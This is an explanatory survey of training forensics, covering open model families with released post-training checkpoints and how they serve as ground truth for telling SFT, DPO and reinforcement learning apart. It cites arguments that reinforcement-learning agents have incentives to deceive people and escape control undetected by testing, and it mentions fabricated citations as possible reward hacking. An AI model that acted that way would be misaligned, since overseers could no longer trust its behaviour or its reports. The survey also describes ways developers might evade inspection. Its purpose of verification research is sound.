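# Open model families with released post-training checkpoints as ground truth for training forensics

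## What training forensics asks and the training stages it tries to tell apart

Training forensics is the attempt to work out from a finished language model how its developer trained it. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). During training, developers adjust the weights in several stages, using different methods. The finished weights include no record of this process, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's account.

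That becomes a problem when something depends on the developer's word. Suppose a company declares that it trained a model only on worked examples, without reinforcement learning, and an inspector wants to check this from the model itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the two parties the Prover and the Verifier, and every inspection in its scheme starts from such a declaration.

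*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes a signed declaration that would include the datasets and their versions, the training scripts, a summary of settings such as learning rate and batch size, and a checksum of the training logs. The signature ties these claims to one exact file, so nobody can swap in another model afterwards without being detected. But it doesn't verify the claims themselves, so a developer can still sign false ones.

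Other proposals involve monitoring training as it happens. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes measurements on chips or network switches that might distinguish pretraining from later training, but notes that someone could disguise a workload by mixing in irrelevant computation. Such monitoring also has to be in place before training begins, whereas a forensic test needs only the model and could in principle cover training that nobody monitored.

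### Why check for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. One reason to single out this method is the worry that it gives models the wrong goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that this can easily happen, either because the reward doesn't match what the designers wanted or because the learned goal differs from theirs in new situations. It proposes building AI without goals of its own instead. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that reinforcement learning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that testing a sufficiently capable agent is unlikely to expose this. They would forbid developers to build such systems. If they are right about testing, an inspector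 can't rely on how a system behaves in tests and needs evidence of how it was made. However, their argument covers long-term planning agents in general, so a test for reinforcement learning would miss a planner built another way.

Reinforcement learning also raises a worry about capability. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) credits it with impressive gains in reasoning, mathematics and coding, which makes it an obvious target for any agreement meant to limit capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, has drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft includes reinforcement learning algorithms among the methods used to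 create frontier models. Training runs above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) would need advance approval and could use only techniques from a list kept by a technical body. The draft leaves open whether reinforcement learning would be on the list.

The same draft limits post-training, the training that follows pretraining, to 10²³ FLOP, which is lower than the 10²⁴ FLOP limit for training runs in general. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would therefore have a good reason to call it pretraining. An earlier report from the institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), focused on the size of pretraining runs but acknowledged that future agreements might have to deal with post-training.

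*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof devices on AI chips that issue "receipts", verifiable records of which data went into a result and what the chips did with that data. Analysts might in principle use the receipts to establish whether a developer trained a model with reinforcement learning. Petrie and colleagues add that knowing this may not be very useful by itself, but they hope later research will connect training methods to safety properties.

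Most leading models now go through some reinforcement learning, so detecting it separates few of them from the rest. It would be more useful to know how much there was, on which tasks and for what reward. A yes-or-no test would still expose a false declaration about whether reinforcement learning was used, and a method that fails this test is unlikely to answer the harder questions. Baker and colleagues also give a reason for wanting training history that is unrelated to reinforcement learning. When a model turns out to be open to malicious use, the authorities may want to know whether somebody trained its safeguards away or whether the safeguards never worked.

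### The stages of training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Developers save many during a long run, mostly so they can resume after a crash, and publish few or none. A stage's starting checkpoint is the checkpoint from which that stage began.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts each next token in web pages, books and code, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable.

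In mid-training, the developer continues training in the same way on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of data, often heavy in mathematics and code. The mixture may include questions with answers, or worked reasoning from other models. This matters for forensics because a model can pick up some of the manner of a trained assistant before post-training officially begins.

A base model is the model that results from pretraining and any mid-training. It continues text, so if given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training is everything the developer then does to make the model follow instructions, reason or use tools.

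Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. For example, a question might ask how many pencils Maya has left if she buys 7 boxes of 12 and gives away 15. Somebody writes out a solution, "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 15 = 69", and training raises the probability of each token in it, given the question and the preceding tokens. SFT uses next-token prediction, as pretraining does, but on different data and usually with the loss computed only on the answer.

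Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a pair of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. For the pencils the preferred answer might be the solution above, and the rejected one "7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 15 = 59". Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ the probability that the starting checkpoint gives to it, y_w the preferred and y_l the rejected answer, β a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two answers counts. The model can satisfy the formula while both answers become less likely, as long as the wrong one falls further.

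Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) dispenses with the written solution. The model gets the pencil question and writes, say, eight attempts of its own. A program extracts the last number from each and awards 1 for 69 and 0 for anything else. Suppose three attempts are right. In a common version of the algorithm the program subtracts the group's average score, 3/8, so each correct attempt gets a push of +5/8 and each wrong one a push of −3/8 (many versions then rescale these numbers). An attempt that reaches 69 by bad reasoning gets the same credit as a sound one. Clay and colleagues write the whole objective as

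$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{c}\,r(x,y)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

in which r is the score for answer y to question x, c a scaling constant, and the last term a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the one that came out of SFT.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Clay and colleagues demonstrated this by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, plateaued for 40 steps and then learned it, while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. They found that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour the starting model almost never shows if near misses earn partial credit. With the all-or-nothing scoring typical of RLVR, however,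 it mostly strengthens behaviour the model already shows. An inspector who finds that a model reliably solves pencil problems therefore learns little about its training, since SFT, DPO and RLVR could each have produced that result.

Besides RLVR, developers use an older method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model trains on the second model's scores, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains. DPO uses the same sort of rankings without the scoring model, and it works from a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers during training. Some people still count DPO as reinforcement learning, so a rule that restricts reinforcement learning would have to specify whether it covers DPO.

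RL-Zero means applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no SFT first. This is valuable for forensics because any difference between the base model and the result comes only from reinforcement learning.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on what another model, the teacher, produces. Often this is SFT on the teacher's written answers. For example, a teacher trained with RLVR writes out solutions to arithmetic problems, perhaps checking its sums twice, and the student learns to copy them. The student's answers may then look like those of a model trained with reinforcement learning, even though the student wasn't. Whoever writes a rule against reinforcement learning has to decide whether it covers such a student. Telling the student apart from a model that was itself trained with reinforcement learning is a hard forensic problem.

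### Three levels of access

How much of this history an inspector could recover depends on what the developer provides. In the most generous case, the developer shares both a starting and a final checkpoint, and the inspector can subtract the first set of weights from the second to get the exact change made by the training in between. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) uses this difference to compare the SFT, DPO and RLVR stages of several published models. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses only the original and fine-tuned weights to search a large public collection of text for documents that could account for the change. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark.

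An agreement could require developers to grant this access. The draft by Scher and colleagues has parties hand over checkpoints of monitored runs on request. A dishonest party might still supply a false starting point. If it had already applied reinforcement learning to the model it presents as the base, the subtraction would show only the changes made after that.

An inspector who has only the final checkpoint has no earlier one to subtract from it. This is usually the case when developers publish the finished weights and keep the earlier ones private. The inspector can still run the model on any text, read off exact probabilities and record its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes. Sometimes the inspector can also guess which public base model the developer started from and, if the guess is right, subtract that model's weights.

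Most outsiders can see only the outputs of the leading commercial systems. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer might recognise an inspector's queries and give them special answers, and that tests of public products cannot reach systems a developer keeps for private use. Closed models also come without a base model for comparison. For that reason, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of whether post-training makes models invent more references, ran its main tests on open models. Comparing closed models from different companies cannot separate the effect of post-training from the models' other differences.

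Even within this level, access varies. *Refinement Provenance Inference* (2026) presents a method to detect whether a developer trained a model on original prompts or on versions polished by another language model. The auditor can only query the trained model, but needs the queries to return probabilities as well as text and also needs the base model, so chat access alone is not enough.

### Ground truth, calibration and transfer

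To test such a method, researchers need models whose training history they already know from another source. This known history, the ground truth, comes from developers who publish a checkpoint after each stage along with the recipe, as the developers of Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 do. Each checkpoint has a stage label, which is the developer's statement of which method produced it. Because the data and code are also published, other people can rerun the stage and compare their result with the checkpoint.

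Without labels showing how models were trained, a forensic test can still classify them, but researchers can't measure its error rate. Suppose a test flags 18 of 100 models for undeclared reinforcement learning. All 18 flags may be correct. Or perhaps only 10 of the 100 models had undeclared reinforcement learning, and the test flagged 9 of them along with 9 of the other 90, so half its flags are wrong. The list of flagged models is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to run the test on models with known training histories and measure how often it flags models that had no reinforcement learning and how often it misses models that did.

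Calibration means doing that and setting the test's cut-off so that the mistakes are tolerable. Transfer means applying the calibrated test to a model outside the labelled set and trusting that its error rate will be about the same there. *Refinement Provenance Inference* does both. Its auditor first fine-tunes "shadow" models from the same base as the target. Because the auditor trained these models, the auditor knows the right answers for them and can use those answers to train a classifier. The auditor then applies the classifier to the target. The method also shows that people can create ground truth when nobody has published any, at least for training runs they can afford.

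Calibration produces a count that anyone with the same checkpoints can reproduce. Transferring the test to a new model requires arguing that the model resembles the labelled ones in the respects the test depends on. This is fairly easy when the target and shadow models share a base. It is much harder for a frontier system, which may be far larger than any model with published stages and may have had far more reinforcement learning. Its developer has also published no labels to check the verdict against.

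## The released model families and the comparisons each one allows

Most published checkpoints with a known training history come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. It released Tülu 3 in November 2024, OLMo 2 between then and spring 2025, and Olmo 3 in November 2025. Pythia, released by the research group EleutherAI in 2023, is the oldest family still in regular use, but it includes no post-training. In autumn 2026, a Swiss group led by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS released version 1.5 of its Apertus models, and the chip maker AMD released Instella-MoE.

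Researchers can use such a family to calibrate a test on the stage labels. They can also compare two checkpoints that differ in one respect, such as the training method, to measure how that difference affects the model. Such comparisons are harder than calibration because most pairs of published checkpoints differ in several respects. In the table below, B stands for billions of weights.

| Family | Sizes | Stages with a published checkpoint | Checkpoints within a stage | Public besides the weights | Main comparison |
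|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07B to 12B | Pretraining only | 154 per model | Data, code | Same run at different steps |
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, RLVR, on Llama 3.1 bases | Stage endpoints only | Post-training data and code | Two RL algorithms from one DPO checkpoint |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | Pretraining steps; RLVR steps at 1B, 7B and 32B | Data, code, logs | Tülu 3's recipe on other bases |
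| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Base; SFT, DPO and RLVR in two lines; RL-Zero at 7B | Base-model steps; RL steps for most models | Data, code, logs | RL with and without earlier SFT |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | Base, SFT, RLVR, then preference training | Major intermediate checkpoints | Data, code | RL before DPO |
| Instella-MoE | 16B, of which 2.8B active | Pretraining, mid-training, base, SFT, DPO, RL with distillation | Stage endpoints only | Data mixtures, code | The usual order in a different architecture |
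| Zephyr | 7B | SFT, DPO, on a Mistral base | Stage endpoints only | Post-training data and code | DPO with no RL after it |
| Llama, Qwen and Gemma pairs | Many | Base and final model | None | Little | Post-trained or not |

### Checkpoints without post-training

A test for post-training needs examples of models that had none, and Pythia provides many. Biderman and colleagues (2023) trained each of eight model sizes twice, once on a text collection and once on the same collection with duplicates removed. They saved every model at step 0, when its weights were still random, then at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then at every multiple of 1,000 up to the final step, 143,000. This gives 154 checkpoints per model, but few studies need them all. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), which studies how models learn language, used 27.

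Any two checkpoints from one Pythia run differ only in the amount of pretraining. If a test detects post-training between them, that is a false positive, so researchers can measure how often the test makes this error across gaps of one step or 100,000 steps.

Pythia is a fairly easy negative example because its developers trained it on ordinary text, without the question-and-answer material that many developers now add in mid-training. Ai2's announcement of its largest OLMo 2 model, *OLMo 2 32B* (2025), describes a mid-training mixture that includes instructions and answers, some of them from Tülu 3's SFT data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report adding instruction data and written-out reasoning to mid-training to prepare the model for post-training. A test that correctly leaves Pythia unflagged might still flag these models.

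Researchers therefore need newer negatives too. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) assembled pretraining checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and two 7B models from the LLM360 project, Amber and Crystal. It used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. Amber's training data was mostly natural language and Crystal's was largely code, so a test that flags Crystal but not Amber may be reacting to code in the data.

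The published 7B, 13B and 32B OLMo 2 base models each average the weights from several mid-training runs. For the 7B model, Ai2 ran mid-training three times on the same 50 billion tokens in different orders. For the 13B and 32B models, it used four runs, one of them on three times as much data as the others. The weight difference between a published base model and its last pretraining checkpoint therefore reflects the averaging as well as the training.

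### The same recipe on different bases

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) trains Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and releases the checkpoint from each stage at 8B, 70B and 405B, along with the training data and code. Meta publishes the base models' weights, so anyone can subtract them from the weights of a Tülu 3 checkpoint. But it does not publish their training data, and the European Open Source AI Index calls the base model "irrevocably closed". Outsiders therefore cannot check whether Llama 3.1's training data already included instruction data, although they can check this for OLMo 2.

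Ai2 trained the OLMo 2 base models itself and post-trained them with a recipe close to Tülu 3's. Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B are therefore similar in size and post-training but have different base models. If a measurement separates SFT from RLVR in one but not the other, the base model is the first explanation to check. The post-training match is looser at 32B, where Ai2 removed examples that mentioned a knowledge cut-off date and kept a synthetic mathematics question only if a majority of five generated answers agreed.

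Tülu 3 8B also has two endpoints, trained with different RL algorithms. The original used proximal policy optimization (PPO), according to Lambert's *Post-training Tutorial*. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how well an attempt will score, and strengthens attempts that beat the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value model and instead compares each attempt with the group average, as in the earlier pencil example. *Welcome to Open Instruct*, Ai2's overview of its post-training code, lists a later GRPO model, Tülu 3.1 8B, under the same SFT and DPO checkpoints as the PPO model.

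Both runs therefore started from identical weights, which makes this the best published comparison of two RL algorithms on a general assistant. But a recipe also includes settings such as the learning rate and the length of the run. With only one run of each recipe, nobody can tell whether a difference between the runs came from the algorithm or from these settings.

In both families, RLVR always comes last, after DPO. A classifier trained on these models could therefore learn to recognise the third stage of post-training rather than RLVR itself. According to Lambert's slides, the team also tried starting RL from the SFT checkpoint. The rewards ended up the same, but the model did worse on tests, so RL in the released models always starts from the DPO checkpoint. To separate the effects of the method from those of its position, researchers need families that order the stages differently.

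### Following one reinforcement learning run

OLMo 2 also includes checkpoints from during the RL stage. Ai2 saved the weights of the smallest and largest models every 20 steps, according to the model cards (the developer's descriptions published with the weights) for *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* and *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct*. The 7B model has RL checkpoints every 60 steps, up to step 360.

These series can show how much reinforcement learning (RL) is needed before a test can detect it. Researchers would subtract the DPO weights from the weights at step 20, step 40, and so on, and record the step at which the test first detects RL. A yes-or-no test calibrated only on finished runs might miss a short RL run.

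The 1B model went through two RL rounds. Ai2 published the result of the first as RLVR1 and started the second from it. Researchers can use these checkpoints to rehearse the case described earlier, in which an inspector is given a false starting point. The inspector receives RLVR1 as the supposed starting checkpoint, while the researcher running the exercise has the DPO checkpoint and knows about both rounds.

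Ai2 has also released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which repeats the first part of the 1B model's pretraining from the same starting weights. Comparing it with the original shows how far two runs of the same recipe diverge. Published comparisons of this kind are rare, but this one covers only early pretraining, long before the model becomes a finished assistant.

### Several lines from one base

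Olmo 3 allows the most varied comparisons. Ai2 trained three lines of models from the Olmo 3 base models. The Think line writes out long reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct line answers directly. Both have SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints at 7B and 32B. The third line, RL-Zero, exists only at 7B.

Ettinger and colleagues trained RL-Zero versions on mathematics, code, precise instruction following, general chat and a mixture of these, and Ai2 later added 3.1 versions for mathematics and code. Earlier experiments mostly used base models with undisclosed training data. If such a model has already seen the test questions, even a meaningless reward can seem to work as well as a correct one. To avoid this problem in RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the pretraining and mid-training data.

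This line makes several comparisons possible:

- Researchers can set the weight difference of RL-Zero beside that of the Think SFT checkpoint. Both start from the same 7B base, although the training questions differ.
- The versions for different tasks share a base and a method. A test that recognises RL on mathematics but misses it on chat has learned something about mathematics.
- RL-Zero puts RLVR first and the Think line puts it third. A measurement that comes out alike in both places is more likely to belong to the method than to the order.

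Ai2 continued the RL training of Olmo 3 Think 32B to produce Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, so researchers can compare shorter and longer RL training at a size where few RL checkpoints have been published.

The Olmo 3 releases have gaps. According to the card for Ai2's *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct*, a saving problem left only the last few checkpoints of that model's RL run. The card also lists both Think and Instruct datasets under every stage, so the Think and Instruct models may share more than their base model. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings, then chose which checkpoints to release. The unreleased runs would have shown how far a measurement moves when only the settings change.

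Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used all three 7B lines and the staged checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B to study how post-training changes a model's ability to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. With only a base and a final model, he could have shown that the judgments changed, but not at which stage.

### Reinforcement learning before preference training

Apertus 1.5 uses a different order of post-training stages from the one Ai2's families share. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT, a second round of SFT on very long documents, RLVR and then DPO. The 8B model has one more stage, which trains it towards a published charter of principles. It has separate repositories for the base, SFT, RL, DPO and final models. The 70B model has only the first four, because DPO is its last stage.

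Researchers can use these checkpoints to test whether traces of RL survive later training. RL is the last training stage in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, but Apertus 1.5 8B went through two more stages after it. An inspector who has only a final checkpoint may well be looking at a model that was trained further after RL, and a test that works on the RL checkpoint but fails on the final one would be of little help.

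In this family, "DPO" covers both ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, called offline DPO, and an online version. In online DPO, the model being trained writes several answers to each question, a second model picks good and bad ones, and the weights change before the next batch, as in reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues used only online DPO at 8B. At 70B, online DPO alone produced short, brittle answers, so they ran offline DPO first. Pooling "DPO" checkpoints across families therefore mixes two procedures.

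Xu and colleagues also compared offline DPO, online DPO and RL by applying each to the same 8B SFT checkpoint. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as word limits, the SFT model scored 80.2. The score was 80.0 after offline DPO, 86.1 after online DPO and 85.8 after RL. IFEval scores can therefore distinguish offline DPO from the other two methods, but not online DPO from RL. The list of released models does not include the two DPO models, but the data and code are public, so others could retrain them.

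The RL runs were fairly short. The 8B model had 480 steps, or about a million attempts, and the 70B model had 180, so researchers who compare the two sizes are also comparing different amounts of RL. They should check which SFT weights they subtract, because RL began after the long-document round and the list has one SFT repository per size.

Instella-MoE returns to the order SFT, DPO, RL, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) lists six released checkpoints, from pretraining to the final Think model. Many of the largest open-weight models are also mixtures of experts, but Tülu 3, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus are not, so a test that works on those four still needs to be checked on Instella-MoE.

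Its last label covers two training steps. After RL on instruction following, Liu and colleagues applied on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and several teacher models supply the training signal. They published a checkpoint only after both steps. During DPO, they also froze the biases that help route tokens to experts, to keep the routing stable, so the lack of change in those biases is not evidence of how DPO affects weights in general.

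### Smaller collections and outside fine-tunes

Zephyr is the simplest example of staged post-training. Hugging Face trained it from the Mistral 7B base with SFT and then DPO. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) traces its chain of repositories, along with those of Tülu 2, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Zephyr is useful because it had no RL after DPO and because its developer was not Ai2, which developed the other four families.

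Two research projects vary the training more systematically than any product release. SimpleRL-Zoo (Zeng et al., 2025) applied RL directly to ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, using largely the same recipe throughout. Like Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, it allows comparisons of the same method on different bases, but without SFT or DPO before the RL. Most of the ten are Qwen models, however. EvoLM (Qi et al., 2025) trained more than 100 models of 1B and 4B parameters from scratch, varying the amounts of pretraining, further pretraining, SFT and RL. Only EvoLM lets researchers change the amount of one stage while holding the others fixed, and only at these small sizes.

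*Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, collected 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, each with a base, an SFT and an "Aligned" model. The lineages are Olmo 3, Tülu 3, Zephyr, SmolLM2, InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade. The "Aligned" label is too broad for forensics because it means DPO in four lineages and some form of RL in the other three. SmolLM2's SFT release also lists a longer-context model as its parent, but the study uses the ordinary published base model. Subtracting that base from the SFT model would count the context extension as part of SFT.

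Models from outside developers make it possible to compare unrelated developers who started from the same checkpoint, which official families rarely allow. *Witness Overlap* (2026) groups public models by their starting checkpoint. Under DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it lists several SFT models from different developers and two models, DeepScaleR and ZR1, that it labels as RL from human feedback. Its registry calls this checkpoint a base, but DeepSeek had already trained it by SFT on answers from its reasoning model R1. Every descendant, including those labelled SFT, therefore has an RL-trained teacher in its history.

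Researchers can also train their own labelled models, and public data makes this much easier. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model under five conditions. Every run used the same 20,000 conversations from the original SFT mixture, and the runs differed only in a small set of added examples. This is about as close to a one-variable comparison as the field gets, though it adds fine-tuning runs without adding any new base models.

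### Plain base-and-instruct pairs

Many developers publish a base model and a finished assistant but no intermediate checkpoints. Laubrock's study includes three such pairs, Gemma 3 at 4B and 12B from Google and Qwen3 8B from Alibaba. Their pretraining data differs from that of Ai2's models, and their post-training was designed for commercial products. They can therefore be used to check whether a test calibrated on Ai2's models also gives sensible results on other developers' models, which more Olmo checkpoints could not show.

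Their labels are coarser because the weight difference covers all of post-training at once. If the developer used the three usual stages one after another, then

$$W_{\text{final}}-W_{\text{base}}=\Delta_{\text{SFT}}+\Delta_{\text{DPO}}+\Delta_{\text{RL}}$$

where W stands for the weights and each Δ for the weight difference of one stage. The pair reveals the sum on the left and none of the terms on the right. A developer that averages several models, or returns to SFT after RL, adds more terms that outsiders may not know about.

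Such a pair can test whether a method detects post-training, but not whether it can distinguish SFT from RL, even if the developer has confirmed using both, because neither checkpoint was trained with only one of them. Sometimes one of the two checkpoints hasn't been released. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, the main rival of their own 32B model, has no released base model.

### How many independent examples there are

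Pythia has 16 models with 154 checkpoints each, or 2,464 checkpoints in total. All of them have the same label, "no post-training". They come from one laboratory and were trained on two versions of the same text collection.

Examples of RL are much scarcer. If we count only checkpoints published at the end of an RL stage, Tülu 3 has four (including the GRPO version), OLMo 2 has five, Olmo 3 has twelve, Apertus 1.5 has two and Instella-MoE has one. Ai2 trained 21 of these 24. The 24 come from twelve base models in five families, and seven of Olmo 3's twelve checkpoints are RL-Zero versions of a single 7B model. The InternLM2, DeepSeekMath and Nemotron-Cascade lineages each add one RL model from a different laboratory, and SimpleRL-Zoo adds more base models but only one more recipe.

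The laboratories also reuse one another's data and methods. Xu and colleagues took some of their SFT prompts from the pool that Ai2 assembled for Olmo 3, and they also used Olmo 3's prompts in preference training. Liu and colleagues used delta learning, the approach behind Olmo 3's preference data. Because of this overlap, Apertus and Instella-MoE are not fully independent evidence about how SFT or DPO looks in general.

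Checkpoints within one run add less still. Statisticians who sample people in clusters, such as households, correct for this with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of observations, m the number in each cluster, ρ the correlation between members of a cluster and n_eff the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Take five RL runs with 20 saved checkpoints each. If measurements within a run correlate at 0.95 (an assumed figure, but plausible for copies saved 20 steps apart), the 100 checkpoints are worth about 5.2 independent ones. Saving the weights twice as often would hardly change that.

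The main analysis in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* used 43,200 answers from twelve checkpoints in three series (Tülu 3 at 8B and 70B, and OLMo 2 at 13B). These series cover two families of base model and two closely related recipes. That was too few for a stable estimate of how much the effect of post-training varies between families, however many answers each model gave. All three base models invented fewer references when the prompt asked for citations, but the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, which the study added later, invented more.

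## How accurate the stage labels are

All of these comparisons depend on the stage labels. The open families' labels are probably accurate about what the developer ran. But a label names only one procedure, while a forensic test may detect the effects of anything the model has learned from. A checkpoint labelled "base" may already have seen millions of answered questions, and one labelled "SFT" may have been trained mostly on the outputs of models trained with reinforcement learning.

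### Post-training data in base models

Olmo 3's mid-training mixture is the best-documented case of post-training material appearing in base training. Of its 100 billion tokens, about 6 billion are instructions with answers, most of them from Flan, an older collection of tasks turned into questions by template. About 8 billion more are written-out reasoning, known as thinking traces. The final stage of base training, which prepares the model to handle long documents, draws about two thirds of its tokens from the same mixture. If that sample kept the mixture's proportions, the 7B base model was trained on roughly 19 billion tokens of post-training material before post-training began.

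Some of the traces come from models that had been trained with RL, such as Alibaba's QwQ-32B and OpenAI's o4-mini. For one dataset, Ettinger and colleagues generated problems with a program, had GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solve them, and used another program to discard the wrong solutions.

Ettinger and colleagues also removed the special markers that normally show where each chat turn begins and ends, and separated the turns with blank lines instead. They did this because, in a trial that kept the markers, the base model printed them in its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. An inspector who looks for chat markers, the most obvious sign of instruction data, will probably find none in the base model's output, even though the model was trained on such data.

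The RL-Zero models' weight differences still come from RL alone, but some of their behaviour may come from mid-training. A model that checks its sums twice may have learned to do so during RL or from QwQ-32B's traces in mid-training.

### Reinforcement learning at second hand

The Think SFT checkpoint has had no RL, but nearly all the answers in its SFT data came from models that had. The 7B version was trained on 2.27 million examples. QwQ-32B generated about 78% of the answers and DeepSeek R1 about 12%, based on the counts Ettinger and colleagues give for each dataset. For many of the coding and instruction-following prompts, they kept only answers that passed automatic checks much like those used in RLVR.

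The preferred answers in the DPO stage include reasoning by another teacher, Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba also trained with RL. Further SFT on those answers made the Olmo model worse, so Ettinger and colleagues paired them with deliberately poorer ones and trained the model on the contrast between the two.

If a test for RL flags the Think SFT checkpoint, the flag is a false positive if the test is meant to detect whether Ai2 ran RL on this model, but it may well be correct if the test is meant to detect behaviour that the model picked up and that RL originally produced. The "SFT" label can only be used to check whether Ai2 ran RL on the model.

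The label "RLVR" is imprecise too. Ettinger and colleagues extended RL to general chat and describe their prompts as covering both verifiable and non-verifiable domains. No simple program can decide which of two friendly replies is better, so some of the reward must come from another kind of judgment. The label also leaves out the amount of training. Olmo 3 Think 32B and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B both count as "RLVR", but the first had 750 RL steps and the second had 2,300. Over the additional steps, the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

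### Whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, count DPO among seven RL algorithms. There is a mathematical case for this. Suppose a developer wants the highest average reward r, minus a penalty of β times the model's divergence from the starting checkpoint. The ideal model for this goal gives each answer y a probability π(y) proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting checkpoint's probability. Solving for the reward gives

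$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+C$$

where C is the same for every answer to a question. It therefore cancels when we compare two answers. If people prefer answer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), then fitting the model to their recorded preferences means minimising exactly the DPO formula given earlier. In theory, DPO and RL from human feedback aim at the same ideal model.

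Ordinary DPO differs from RL in procedure because it trains on fixed preference pairs, without scoring the model's own attempts. Ettinger and colleagues accordingly describe SmolLM, which was trained with SFT and DPO, as a model without RL, and Shiromani reports DPO separately from RLVR and RL-Zero.

The definition of RL can greatly change how accurate a classifier looks. Mukherjee and colleagues measured update sparsity, the share of individual weights that a stage left unchanged, for ten pairs of checkpoints that they class as RL. It ranged from 68.5% to 96%, compared with 6% to 15% for the SFT stages they examined. A rule that labels a stage as RL when it leaves more than 60% of the weights unchanged would be right about all ten under their definition. But only four of the ten stages trained the model on its own scored answers, while the other six used DPO or related methods that work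 from fixed data. If only the first kind counts as RL, six of the ten labels are false positives.

Rejection sampling causes the opposite problem, because a developer could honestly declare "SFT only" for a model that learned from automatic scores on its own answers. The model writes several answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains the model on the rest. In the pencil example, the model would learn to reproduce its three correct attempts, while RLVR would also make the five wrong ones less likely. Mukherjee and colleagues label rejection sampling as SFT, yet one such run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, well within their range for RL.

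For forensics, it makes more sense to keep DPO separate from RL and to ask whether scores on the model's own answers shaped its training. By that test, rejection sampling and online DPO are closer to RL than ordinary DPO is. A regulator who wants the broader definition can combine the categories later, but nobody can separate them if the dataset records only "RL".

### Wrong starting checkpoints

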